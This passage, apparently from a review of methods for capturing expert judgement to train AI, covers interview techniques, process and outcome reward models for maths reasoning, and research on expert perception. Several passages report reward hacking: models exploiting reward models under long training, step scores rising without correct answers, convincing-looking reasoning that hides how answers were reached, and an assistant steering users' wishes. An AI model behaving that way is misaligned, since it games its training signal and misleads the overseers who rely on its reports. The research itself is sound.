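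2. **Building the timeline.** She tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then retells it, and together they add times and mark each decision. At 14:00 the boy's temperature was 39.5°C and his pulse 170. At 14:50 his temperature was 37.8°C and his pulse 165. At 15:00 she saw him for the first time, and by 15:01 she had stopped the discharge. Her first account skipped over that minute.
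3. **Probing cues and goals.** For each decision, the interviewer asks what she saw and heard, what she expected to happen next, what she was trying to achieve and what else she considered. She recalls that the boy did not look up when she reached the bed and that his pulse had hardly fallen with his temperature. She was not yet trying to find out what he had. She wanted to rule out the one illness that could kill him that night.
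4. **Asking "what if".** The interviewer changes one detail at a time. If his pulse had dropped to 120, she would have watched him for another hour. If he had fought the nurse who took his blood, she would have worried less.

The interview has now replaced "looks unwell" with two cues that a junior doctor can check, and shown how each affects the paediatrician's decision. An ordinary label for this case, "sepsis", would give none of this information.

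These answers still have the weaknesses of any report made after the event. She knows how the case ended, so she may remember the boy's stillness as more striking than it was. The hospital's chart can confirm his pulse but not whether she noticed it. The "what if" answers are even more doubtful, because they describe thoughts she never had. An interviewer could test them by asking her to judge new cases that differ only in those details.

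NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a collection of success stories from practitioners of these methods, describes a real project of this kind. Researchers held 14 critical decision interviews with doctors, from interns to senior staff, and collected 23 accounts of real incidents. They used the cues in these accounts to write six training scenarios about sepsis in children. Experienced doctors recognised sepsis in the scenarios more often than trainees did. This suggests that recognising sepsis in the scenarios depends on experience, but it does not show that trainees who practise on them get better.

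### Shorter interviews and weak interviewers

*Applied cognitive task analysis* is a related method meant for non-researchers. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018) taught it to 25 engineers at a petroleum additives company so that they could interview one another (*Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*).

The expert first divides a task into three to six steps and picks the one that takes the most thought. This can take half an hour. The interviewer then spends up to two hours on that step, asking a set of questions called a *knowledge audit*. For example, the interviewer asks about a time when the expert noticed something that others had missed, or when the expert's judgement differed from what the equipment indicated. The results go into a table that lists what makes the step hard, why novices struggle with it, and which cues and strategies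 help.

The questions alone do not guarantee useful answers. In one group of engineers, the interviewee gave one-word and sometimes condescending replies, apparently because of a difference in seniority, yet felt confident that the information was solid. Other pairs used the same questions and produced much richer accounts. So a developer who buys expert interviews also needs a skilled interviewer, and cannot rely on the expert to say when an interview has failed. The engineers and experienced analysts judged the results useful, but Gore and colleagues did not test whether novices learned from them.

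### Whether trainees learn more

Gore and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon that compared learning from training based on cognitive task analysis with learning from training whose content came from other sources. Training based on cognitive task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (Hedges's *g*). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person trained this way would outscore about 81% of the comparison group.

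An effect of 0.87 is large for any kind of teaching, but it comes from fairly few studies. Results also varied widely with the type of interview and the training setting, so 0.87 is a poor forecast for any particular programme.

More recent trials come from surgery. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies, ten of them randomised trials, with 327 participants in total.

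| Outcome | Trials pooled | Advantage over conventional training (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the procedure | 4 | 1.36 | 0.67 to 2.05 |
| Technical performance, surgical trainees | 4 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.96 |
| Technical performance, with a medical-student trial added | 5 | 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.85 |

An advantage of 2.06 standard deviations would put the average trainee ahead of about 98% of the comparison group, which is hard to believe as a typical benefit. The studies averaged only 27 participants, and small trials are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Edwards and colleagues also had some concern about bias, partly because the trials' original plans were unavailable.

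Only one of the trials, by Velmahos and colleagues, reported patient outcomes, and Edwards and colleagues rated its methods as high quality. In it, trainees learned to insert a catheter into a large central vein. Those whose course was based on cognitive task analysis knew more and performed the procedure better on real patients than those trained conventionally. They caused no complications, while the other group caused two, though the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference.

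Two studies of medical students found that training based on cognitive task analysis gave no advantage in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's finer points. Students can still learn the content. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes a trial in which 100 medical students studied a hand operation with either an interactive app based on cognitive task analysis or a video lecture. The app group averaged 89.3% on a multiple-choice test and the lecture group 75.6%.

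The students who used the interactive app might have done better than those given a lecture even if the app had contained only what surgeons say unprompted, because the two formats differ in more than content. In another trial covered by the same review, the comparison group received no extra materials. To isolate the value of the interviews, researchers would have to build two versions of the same course, one from experts' free descriptions and one from their prompted answers.

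Practitioners report even larger gains. In a project that NDMA describes, researchers studied just two expert operators of mine detectors and based a training programme on how they worked. Soldiers' detection rates rose from about 15% to 87% after 15 hours of training. The gain is too large to dismiss, but the summary compares soldiers only with their own earlier performance, so some of it may simply reflect 15 hours of practice. NDMA also invited members to submit successes, so the collection doesn't show how often such projects fail.

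### Interviews as training data for language models

A language model can learn from a transcript in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate an expert's answers into rules. Zou and Xu argue that this makes deep interviews worthwhile again. But the expert still has to put her knowledge into words, which was always harder than translating her answers into rules.

The *BC Protocol* pairs an expert with an interviewer who knows the field well enough to follow but not well enough to share the expert's assumptions. They discuss one judgement at a time, and they do so aloud because experts tend to delete their false starts when they write. The interviewer looks for skipped steps and asks "what if" questions that change unstated assumptions. The interviewer also decides when to stop, because the expert would stop as soon as the answer seemed obvious to her.

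Zou and Xu tested this on judgements about fiction, mainly detective stories and mysteries. They were the only participants, with Bo Zou asking the questions and Chao Xu acting as the expert. They produced 20 reasoning texts from their conversations, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every text from 1 to 5 on five qualities without being told how it had been produced.

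| Quality | Dialogue | Expert alone | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning (hesitation, self-correction) | 4.80 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | No |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | No |
| "What if" reasoning | 1.50 | 1.20 | No |

*Average ratings, from Zou and Xu.*

The dialogue clearly did better only on naturalness, and that result is close to true by definition. Judges gave high marks for naturalness to texts that contained hesitation and self-correction, which people produce when they speak and remove when they write. Zou and Xu also deliberately kept these features when they edited the transcripts. Recording Xu talking alone would have been a useful control, because it would have separated the effect of speaking from the effect of Zou's questions.

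The rating for unstated assumptions comes closest to measuring omitted steps, and the dialogue had no advantage over Xu's solo texts on it. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given the solo texts credit for technical terms that compress several steps into one. They also point out that neither of them had training in this kind of questioning. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment gives no evidence that the interviews recovered what Xu would otherwise have left out. Xu's solo texts also packed in more information, which may help a model more than hesitation does.

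Zou and Xu also report that agreement among the judges on naturalness was about zero (−0.06, where 1 is perfect). This is puzzling because all three judges gave the dialogues almost 5 and the solo texts little more than 1 on average, which should make their agreement across the 40 texts close to perfect. Zou and Xu attribute the figure to the lack of variation within each group, but that would explain it only if they had calculated agreement for each group separately.

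The 20 dialogues took about three hours, or nine minutes per text for both people. If an expert needs ten seconds for a verdict, she could give 54 verdicts in those nine minutes, without an interviewer. Zou and Xu say that writing alone took roughly as long as the dialogues but give no timings for it.

They did not train a model in this study, but in a companion paper, *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), they used about 100 texts from such dialogues to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They tested it on 20 decision points in stories, each with a better and a worse way to continue, and measured how much more strongly the story's context favoured the better option. The average rose from 14.4 to 23.9 after training, while the equivalent measure for 20 factual questions did not improve.

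This is weak evidence that the model acquired Xu's judgement. Zou and Xu tested seven saved versions of the model on the same 20 pairs and chose the one with the best statistical result (*p* = 0.041, one-sided). Only one of the other six had a *p*-value below 0.05. On 20 passages from published fiction, the trained model also gave the real text a lower probability than the untrained model did. Zou and Xu reply that training narrows a model's predictions in general without harming its ability to compare options. This is plausible, since probabilities for factual text also fell.

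More importantly for anyone choosing between records, they compared the trained model only with the same model before training. To find out whether the questioning helped, they would need to train the same model separately on Xu's solo texts and on Xu's bare choices between options, using the same number of expert hours for each. They also did not ask people to judge the model's writing. In early trials, models trained on the transcripts kept answering in dialogue even when the prompt asked for prose, so the models had certainly learned the format.

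Developers can also use interviews without training a model on them. Cervera proposes storing interviews with retiring energy engineers so that a language model can search them when it answers a question, but has not yet reported results. Developers can instead put steps from interviews into a model's prompt, as Cho and colleagues did with the expert tutors' framework, though steps inferred from experts' replies scored higher.

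Interviews can also improve the labels that developers buy. In another of NDMA's cases, experienced assessors looked at photographs of damaged cars and described the cues they used to classify the damage. Novices trained on these cues for two to three weeks could then do the labelling, which quadrupled the number of available annotators and cut the average cost of a label by 30%. The experts gave a few interviews instead of thousands of verdicts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the novices' labels match the experts', but the summary reports only that the novices' performance improved dramatically.

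Interviewers also decide which remarks to keep. Zou and Xu leave out remarks such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because they think such intuitions cannot become reasoning that a model could reuse. In the hospital example, that rule would discard "he looks unwell" before anyone had asked what the paediatrician saw. An interviewer using the critical decision method would start from Xu's remark and ask which word first sounded wrong.

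## Grading each step of the learner's work

An expert can also teach by marking each step of the learner's attempt, as a maths teacher marks homework. Unlike a think-aloud trace or an interview, these step labels don't require her to describe how she would reach the answer herself. She only has to recognise mistakes, which she may be able to do even if she couldn't explain how she would have avoided them.

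A step label is a verdict label on a smaller piece of work. It gives no reason, but it shows where the learner went wrong. The learner also wrote the graded text, so it doesn't have to imitate unfamiliar wording, which seemed to hold models back in Chandra and colleagues' experiments with human solutions.

### A right answer with a wrong third step

Suppose a box holds 64 beads, of which 10 are red and 6 are blue, and a language model has to work out what fraction are red or blue. It writes:

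1. There are 10 + 6 = 16 red or blue beads.
2. The fraction is 16/64.
3. Cancelling the 6 on the top and the bottom gives 1/4.
4. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but cancelling digits like that is not a valid method. If 26 of the beads were red or blue, the same step would turn 26/64 into 2/4, when the correct value is 13/32. A program that checks only final answers would reward the original solution, and training would make the model more likely to cancel digits again.

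A *process reward model* is a reward model that learns from step labels. After each step it returns a probability that the step is correct, and training lowers the usual penalty, −log of the probability it gave to the grader's mark. To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies them, which gives the model's estimate that every step is correct. With made-up scores for the bead problem:

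| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the 6s | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

An *outcome reward model* learns only from whether each training solution reached the right answer, so both solutions would count as correct in its training data.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for the scores. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which improves the answers without changing the language model. In reinforcement learning, the step scores serve as rewards, so training can discourage step 3 without also discouraging steps 1 and 2.

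### Early comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers discarded about 20% of this data because the annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

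At test time, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often at least one step was wrong.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
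| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

*Error rates from Uesato and colleagues. The models that learned from final answers also had five worked examples in their prompt.*

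Uesato and colleagues conclude that feedback on final answers is enough to get answers right, but that sound reasoning needs feedback on the process or a reward model that imitates such feedback. But they also count imitating human-written solutions as process supervision. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of step labels, and the differences there are small and uncertain. The 4.4% becomes 0.6% if a mistake counts only when both annotators found it, and 8.3% if one annotator is enough. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the human-written solutions and from a reward model trained without step labels.

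Unexpectedly, that outcome reward model's scores agreed more often with the annotators' step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* repeated the comparison on a larger scale at OpenAI, using models based on GPT-4 and harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition maths. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They then supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They knew the final answers but did not see reference solutions, because these might have biased them towards one method. They could mark a step as right, wrong, or neutral if it was correct but made no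 progress, so the labels recorded a little about progress as well as correctness.

The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their current reward model rated highly. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions, so a developer with a fixed budget for graders should select the solutions they grade carefully.

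Given many solutions to each problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote. The outcome reward model was trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label type from that of the training data.

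For a more controlled test, the researchers used their large process reward model instead of human graders. They gave smaller reward models the same solutions with three kinds of label. The bead solution shows how the labels differ.

| Source of the label | Label for the solution that cancels the 6s |
|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Right |
| Large model's verdict on the whole solution | Wrong |
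| Large model's marks on the steps | Right, right, wrong |

Step marks gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's verdicts came next, and final-answer checks did worst. It is debatable which of these last two is the fair outcome baseline. *Let's Verify Step by Step* leaves the choice to readers but favours the verdicts, because final-answer checks mislabel solutions that reach the right answer by luck, and these are probably unusually common in maths datasets.

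The right baseline for step grading depends on what a developer wants to know. If an expert is going to read each solution anyway, and the developer is deciding whether she should mark the steps or give a verdict, the developer should compare her step marks with verdicts from the same expert. If the developer has an answer key, the main comparison should be with final-answer checks.

The extra work of marking steps also depends on whether there is an answer key. The labellers mostly stopped at the first wrong step. Without an answer key, a grader has to look for a mistake to reach a verdict, so recording where she found it takes little extra time. A matched-budget comparison would then be much like a comparison per solution, and step marks would win. With an answer key, the developer can get a practically unlimited number of verdicts for free and has to weigh each marked solution against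 them.

The paper attributes its disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. In its simulations, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew. The harder problems may also have contributed, because when most attempts contain a mistake, knowing that an attempt failed is not very informative.

### Step labels without a grader

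*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels solution steps without human graders, using problems with known answers. To label step 3, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model finish it several times. A common rule marks the step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

This takes a lot of computation because each step needs its own completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of completions by testing the middle of the solution first, then searching only the half that contains the first mistake. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128.

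The resulting labels contain no new expert judgement, because the only human contribution is the answer key and the rest comes from the language model's ability to finish the problem. They also measure whether a particular model can still reach the answer from a given step, which is not what a grader judges. Step 3 of the bead solution leaves the model with 1/4, so nearly every completion will end in the right answer and the program will mark the step correct.

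*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes two ways a step can be mislabelled. A sound step can look wrong because the model fails to finish the problem, or a wrong step can look sound because the model corrects the mistake later. The second error has become more common as models have learned to check their own work. This kind of labelling also takes a lot of computing time, and the researchers used about 23,040 hours on A100 chips to label nearly a million steps.

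*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic labels with the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and with labels from a language model acting as judge. Reward models trained on the human labels were best at locating mistakes, although that dataset was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. Those trained on automatic labels were worst, despite having the most data. The order reversed when the models were used to choose the best of eight solutions.

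The reversal makes sense because automatic labels estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer, and a best-of-eight test counts final answers. Human graders add information about where the reasoning fails. A developer who tests only final answers could easily conclude that this information is worthless.

### How much a final verdict can reveal about the steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that verdicts on whole attempts can sometimes replace step labels. They assume that every step has a hidden value and that the outcome is the sum of these values. A shopper could similarly work out the price of each item from receipts that show only totals. If bread and milk cost £3, bread and eggs £5, and milk and eggs £4, then bread costs £2, milk £1 and eggs £3. When the totals are noisy, the learner estimates the step values by regression, much as policy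 capturing recovers a judge's weights.

The proof assumes that each step of a good solution appears reasonably often in the training data, in the situation where the solution would take it. Whole solutions need not appear. For example, if a task has ten steps with two options each and the data come from random choices, a particular complete solution appears on average once in 1,024 attempts, but each correct option appears in half of them. Earlier analyses seemed to require that the data cover complete solutions, which is why learning from outcomes looked so much harder.

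Under these assumptions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels, but only by a *polynomial factor*, which grows as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates this factor for learning from a fixed set of attempts. For *H* steps and a tolerated shortfall of ε, learning from outcomes requires on the order of *H*⁴/ε² attempts, compared with *H*³/ε² when every step has its own reward. Ignoring constants, a 20-step task would need about 20 times as many attempts with outcomes as with step rewards.

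As a rough rule, if marking 20 steps takes an expert 20 times as long as giving one verdict, the two methods make about equally good use of her time. If she has to read all 20 steps to reach a verdict anyway, marking them is a much better use of it.

Many tasks, however, such as proofs, succeed only if every step is correct. Ren and Xie also study tasks of this kind, where the outcome is the product of the step values instead of their sum. The number of attempts needed can then double with each added step, even when the data cover every individual step well.

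Suppose a combination lock has 20 switches, and only one of its 1,048,576 settings opens it. A learner who tries settings at random sees almost nothing but failures, and a failure with 19 correct switches looks the same as a failure with none. By Ren and Xie's bound, a learner facing their hardest 20-step tasks needs at least 262,144 random attempts before its average shortfall can drop below one eighth. A grader who marked every switch would reveal the whole combination on the first attempt. A grader who marked only the first wrong switch would need to mark at most 20 attempts, provided the learner could correct that switch and try again.

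*The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds another obstacle in long tasks. Each later step makes it harder to tell a good early step from a bad one, since a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. If 85% of the signal survives each step, only about 4% is left after 20 steps, and judging the early step takes about 26 times as much data. In the paper's example of a factory with 50 stages, 10,000 final inspections would be enough to judge roughly the last 47. Having a model finish the same attempt many times helps less than the number of completions suggests, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

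Short tasks can also be hard to learn from outcomes alone. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose its own attempts and again find that outcomes are often sufficient. But they also construct a two-step task where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward after each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

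These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how much the outcome reveals about the quality of each step. If the outcome is a sum over steps, every step contributes to it, and data with good coverage lets the learner estimate each contribution. But when one mistake ruins the outcome, or later steps obscure the effects of earlier ones, most outcomes carry little information about any particular step.

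How well outcome supervision works also depends on the learner's starting ability. A learner that gets each of 20 steps right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. One that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of them, so its successes and failures are both informative. Outcome supervision can therefore be practical for a capable model on a task where it would be hopeless for a beginner.

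None of the theorems covers a flaw that doesn't affect the outcome. The bead solution gets full marks for its answer, so more verdicts on the same problem would never reveal the cancelled digits. Verdicts on other problems would reveal the mistake, because cancelling digits usually gives a wrong answer.

### Practice since DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how much outcome rewards could improve a capable model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Training then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would receive a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raised the accuracy of the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024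 maths competition.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps. It had found that a model under long training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and that retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so with R1-Zero it skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

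When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every answer is exactly average, so an outcome reward gives the model no guidance. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems from MATH and 82.9% of problems from a harder set. Their method uses step scores only for these problems. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit when good steps follow it. When at least one answer is right and one is wrong, the reward depends only on the final-answer check.

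This raised average accuracy by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. When Agrawal and colleagues instead trained a model to maximise step scores directly, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Rewarding how reasoning looks may also teach a model to write convincing steps that reveal little about how it reached its answer. The step scores in these experiments came from reward models trained mainly on machine-made labels, so the gains do not show what an expert's marks would contribute.

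Outcome supervision can now also train step checkers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model solutions written by others and had it reason about each one, mark every step, and then predict whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded the model only for that last prediction. The idea is that checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so training reinforces careful checking.

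They tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Automatic step labels | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcome labels, new method | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcome labels, new method | 85.2 |

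*Average F1 scores, which balance success on faulty and faultless solutions, from Fan and colleagues.*

The new method needed only about 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. A reward model trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5, but the comparison is unfair because that reward model was based on an older model and returned its scores without reasoning first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether human step labels would improve a modern checker further.

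Since the untrained models already found many of the mistakes, outcome training probably taught them more to apply knowledge they already had than to learn what makes a step wrong. That may be enough in school and competition maths, which language models have seen a lot of. It is less likely to be enough for a specialised task judged by an expert's private standards.

Fan and colleagues expect the method to weaken if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome. Their gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses software tools. Solutions like the one with the beads could even teach the model to overlook faulty steps. If outcome labels record only the final answer, a model that notices the cancelled digits and predicts "wrong" loses its reward, even though the step is faulty,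 because the final answer is right.

### Fields without an answer key

Mathematicians can usually agree on where one step ends and the next begins, and whether each is correct, but doctors and ethicists often cannot. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many open-ended tasks cannot be checked automatically. For these tasks, developers use learned reward models, rubrics and language model judges, whose scores only approximate what people want.

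Automatic step labels don't help in such fields, because a program can't check whether a completion has reached the right answer unless it already has that answer. Some medical questions have checkable answers, and Zheng and colleagues describe a system, MedS³, that uses such questions to expand about 8,000 human-selected examples. But cases with checkable answers are often unlike those on which doctors most value a colleague's opinion.

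This makes an expert's own marks more valuable in fields without an answer key, and they add relatively little work because she has to read the whole answer whatever she records. Uesato and colleagues also recommend process feedback where the outcome can't be measured reliably and completely. In their example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If an evaluator instead grades each action when it happens, the assistant earns no reward for changing what users will want later.

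Marking each step is harder, however. Suppose a model advises a hospital on a patient who refuses an operation. It writes that the patient understands the risks, that she has clearly refused, that competent adults may refuse treatment, and that the surgeon should therefore not operate. An ethicist may accept the first three statements and still reject the conclusion, because the answer doesn't address whether the patient's family had pressured her. The ethicist can only mark the last step as wrong, although the fault is that omission.

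Steps in a diagnosis also depend on one another. A model may correctly note that a boy's temperature has fallen, which is reassuring unless his pulse is still fast. Whether the model was right to treat the temperature as a good sign depends on what it later does with the pulse. Many medical and ethical judgements weigh considerations against each other, so one poor argument need not ruin the conclusion. Multiplying step scores would then be the wrong way to combine them, because a single low score would pull down the whole result. Adding them might suit such cases better, but someone would still have to decide how much each consideration should count.

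Graders will also disagree more. Uesato and colleagues had to discard a fifth of their data in school maths, even though the annotators had a reference solution. Two careful ethicists from different traditions could mark the same step in opposite ways, and a reward model trained on their pooled marks might match neither. A developer could have several experts mark a small set of answers independently, then collect step labels only for the kinds of step on which they agree.

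For the rest, a more open question may work better than asking whether each step is right or wrong. The developer could ask the expert to mark the first point where she would have done something different and write what she would have done. In the hospital case, she would add the question about the family. Her answer would show part of her own process and would need the same checks as any other rationale.

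## What it means to perceive a case as an expert does

An ethicist who would have asked about the patient's family noticed something the model missed, and she noticed it before she began to argue. Another ethicist could give the same verdict and the same reason and still perceive the case differently.

### Two ethicists, one verdict and one reason

Suppose the patient is an 80-year-old woman who refuses an operation that would probably save her life. Her daughter sits by the bed and answers most of the doctor's questions. When the doctor asks the woman directly, she glances at her daughter and says that she doesn't want to be a burden. Two ethicists, C and D, advise the surgeon to wait and speak to her alone. Both write, "It isn't clear that the refusal is her own."

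C sees a daughter putting pressure on her mother, while D sees a mother trying to spare her daughter. The next day, the mother refuses again with only the doctor in the room. C is now satisfied, because the daughter wasn't there to pressure her. D is not, because a mother who wants to spare her daughter will do so whether or not the daughter is listening. D would ask the mother what she would choose if someone else could look after her.

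Perceiving a case has at least four parts, and on the first day C and D differed on only one of them:

- *Attention* is what the expert looks at or listens to. C and D both caught the glance, the daughter's answers and the remark about being a burden.
- *Grouping* is which features she takes together. Both connected these three. Someone who heard the remark on its own might have taken it for politeness.
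- *Seeing-as* is what kind of case it is to her. C saw pressure and D saw protectiveness.
- *Salience* is what stands out to her as a reason to act. For both, it was the glance.

Yuan (2026) similarly argues in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that experts can act alike while understanding a situation differently. Yuan proposes a conceptual model, so evidence for its separate parts has to come from experiments.

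### Groups of pieces on a chessboard

The best-known evidence on grouping comes from chess. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) describes how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players. The masters considered no more moves and looked no further ahead, but the moves they considered were better. They could also put back about 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces in a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds.

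Chase and Simon repeated the test with one master, one good club player and one beginner. The master put back about 16 pieces from middle-game positions of 24 to 26, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

They propose that a master holds no more items in short-term memory than anyone else, but that each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, which they call a *chunk*. They timed the players as they rebuilt each position and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. A later experiment, *Chunks in Expert Chess Memory*, found much the same timings, but its masters used considerably larger chunks.

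Later research found that experts keep some memory advantage even on random boards. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with memory for scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results. This supports the idea of chunks, because a few familiar patterns will turn up by chance even on a random board. It is harder to explain if experts see only the position as a whole.

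Evidence of grouping also comes from radiology. *Inversion effects in the expert classification of mammograms and faces* found that turning mammograms (breast X-rays) upside down lowered experienced radiologists' scores to the level of residents, who did equally well either way up. Inversion leaves every spot and line intact, so the experienced radiologists must have been using something about the arrangement that the residents had not yet learned to use.

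These experiments reveal less about the other parts of perception. Two masters could group the same five pieces, yet one might see a strong attack and the other an overextended one. Chase and Simon thought that players perceive a position too quickly to describe how they do it. They also thought that eye movements show roughly where a player is looking but not what information the player takes in.

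### Recognising a type of fire

An expert who recognises a case as a familiar type may know what to do from that alone. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied this in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the work behind Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision. They interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about an unusual fire where they had been in command, and examined 156 points where a commander could have acted differently.

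Fewer than 12% of these decisions showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical of some kind and took the typical action for that kind. In Klein's later accounts of the theory, a commander who recognises the situation also knows what to expect next and which cues to watch. Seeing a situation as one of a kind would then shape both what the commander attends to and what stands out.

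The interviewers first pressed for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted other descriptions only when they found none, which biased the interviews against the conclusion they reached. But the commanders rarely felt that they were choosing between options, and the researchers had to infer what the options had been. Klein and colleagues accept that introspection is only indirect evidence, and commanders could not have reported any comparisons that had become automatic.

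### A bad feeling about a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. In an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine, radiologists detected abnormalities in chest X-rays with 70% accuracy after seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image seemed, then marked where they thought the abnormality was. With a single breast on the screen, they scored 1.16 on *d′*, a measure of how reliably people separate normal from abnormal images, on which guessing scores 0. A reader with that score and no bias towards either answer would get about 72% right if half the images were abnormal. But the radiologists' marks were no closer to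 the abnormality than expected by chance.

The radiologists could even tell that something was wrong from the patient's other breast, which had no visible lesion, with a d′ of 0.59 (about 62% correct). *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) found that radiologists rated mammograms of women who later developed cancer as more abnormal than those of healthy women.

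If Evans and colleagues are right, a radiologist can see an image as abnormal without attending to any particular abnormality. A radiologist with such an impression would have nothing to outline when asked to highlight the evidence for it.

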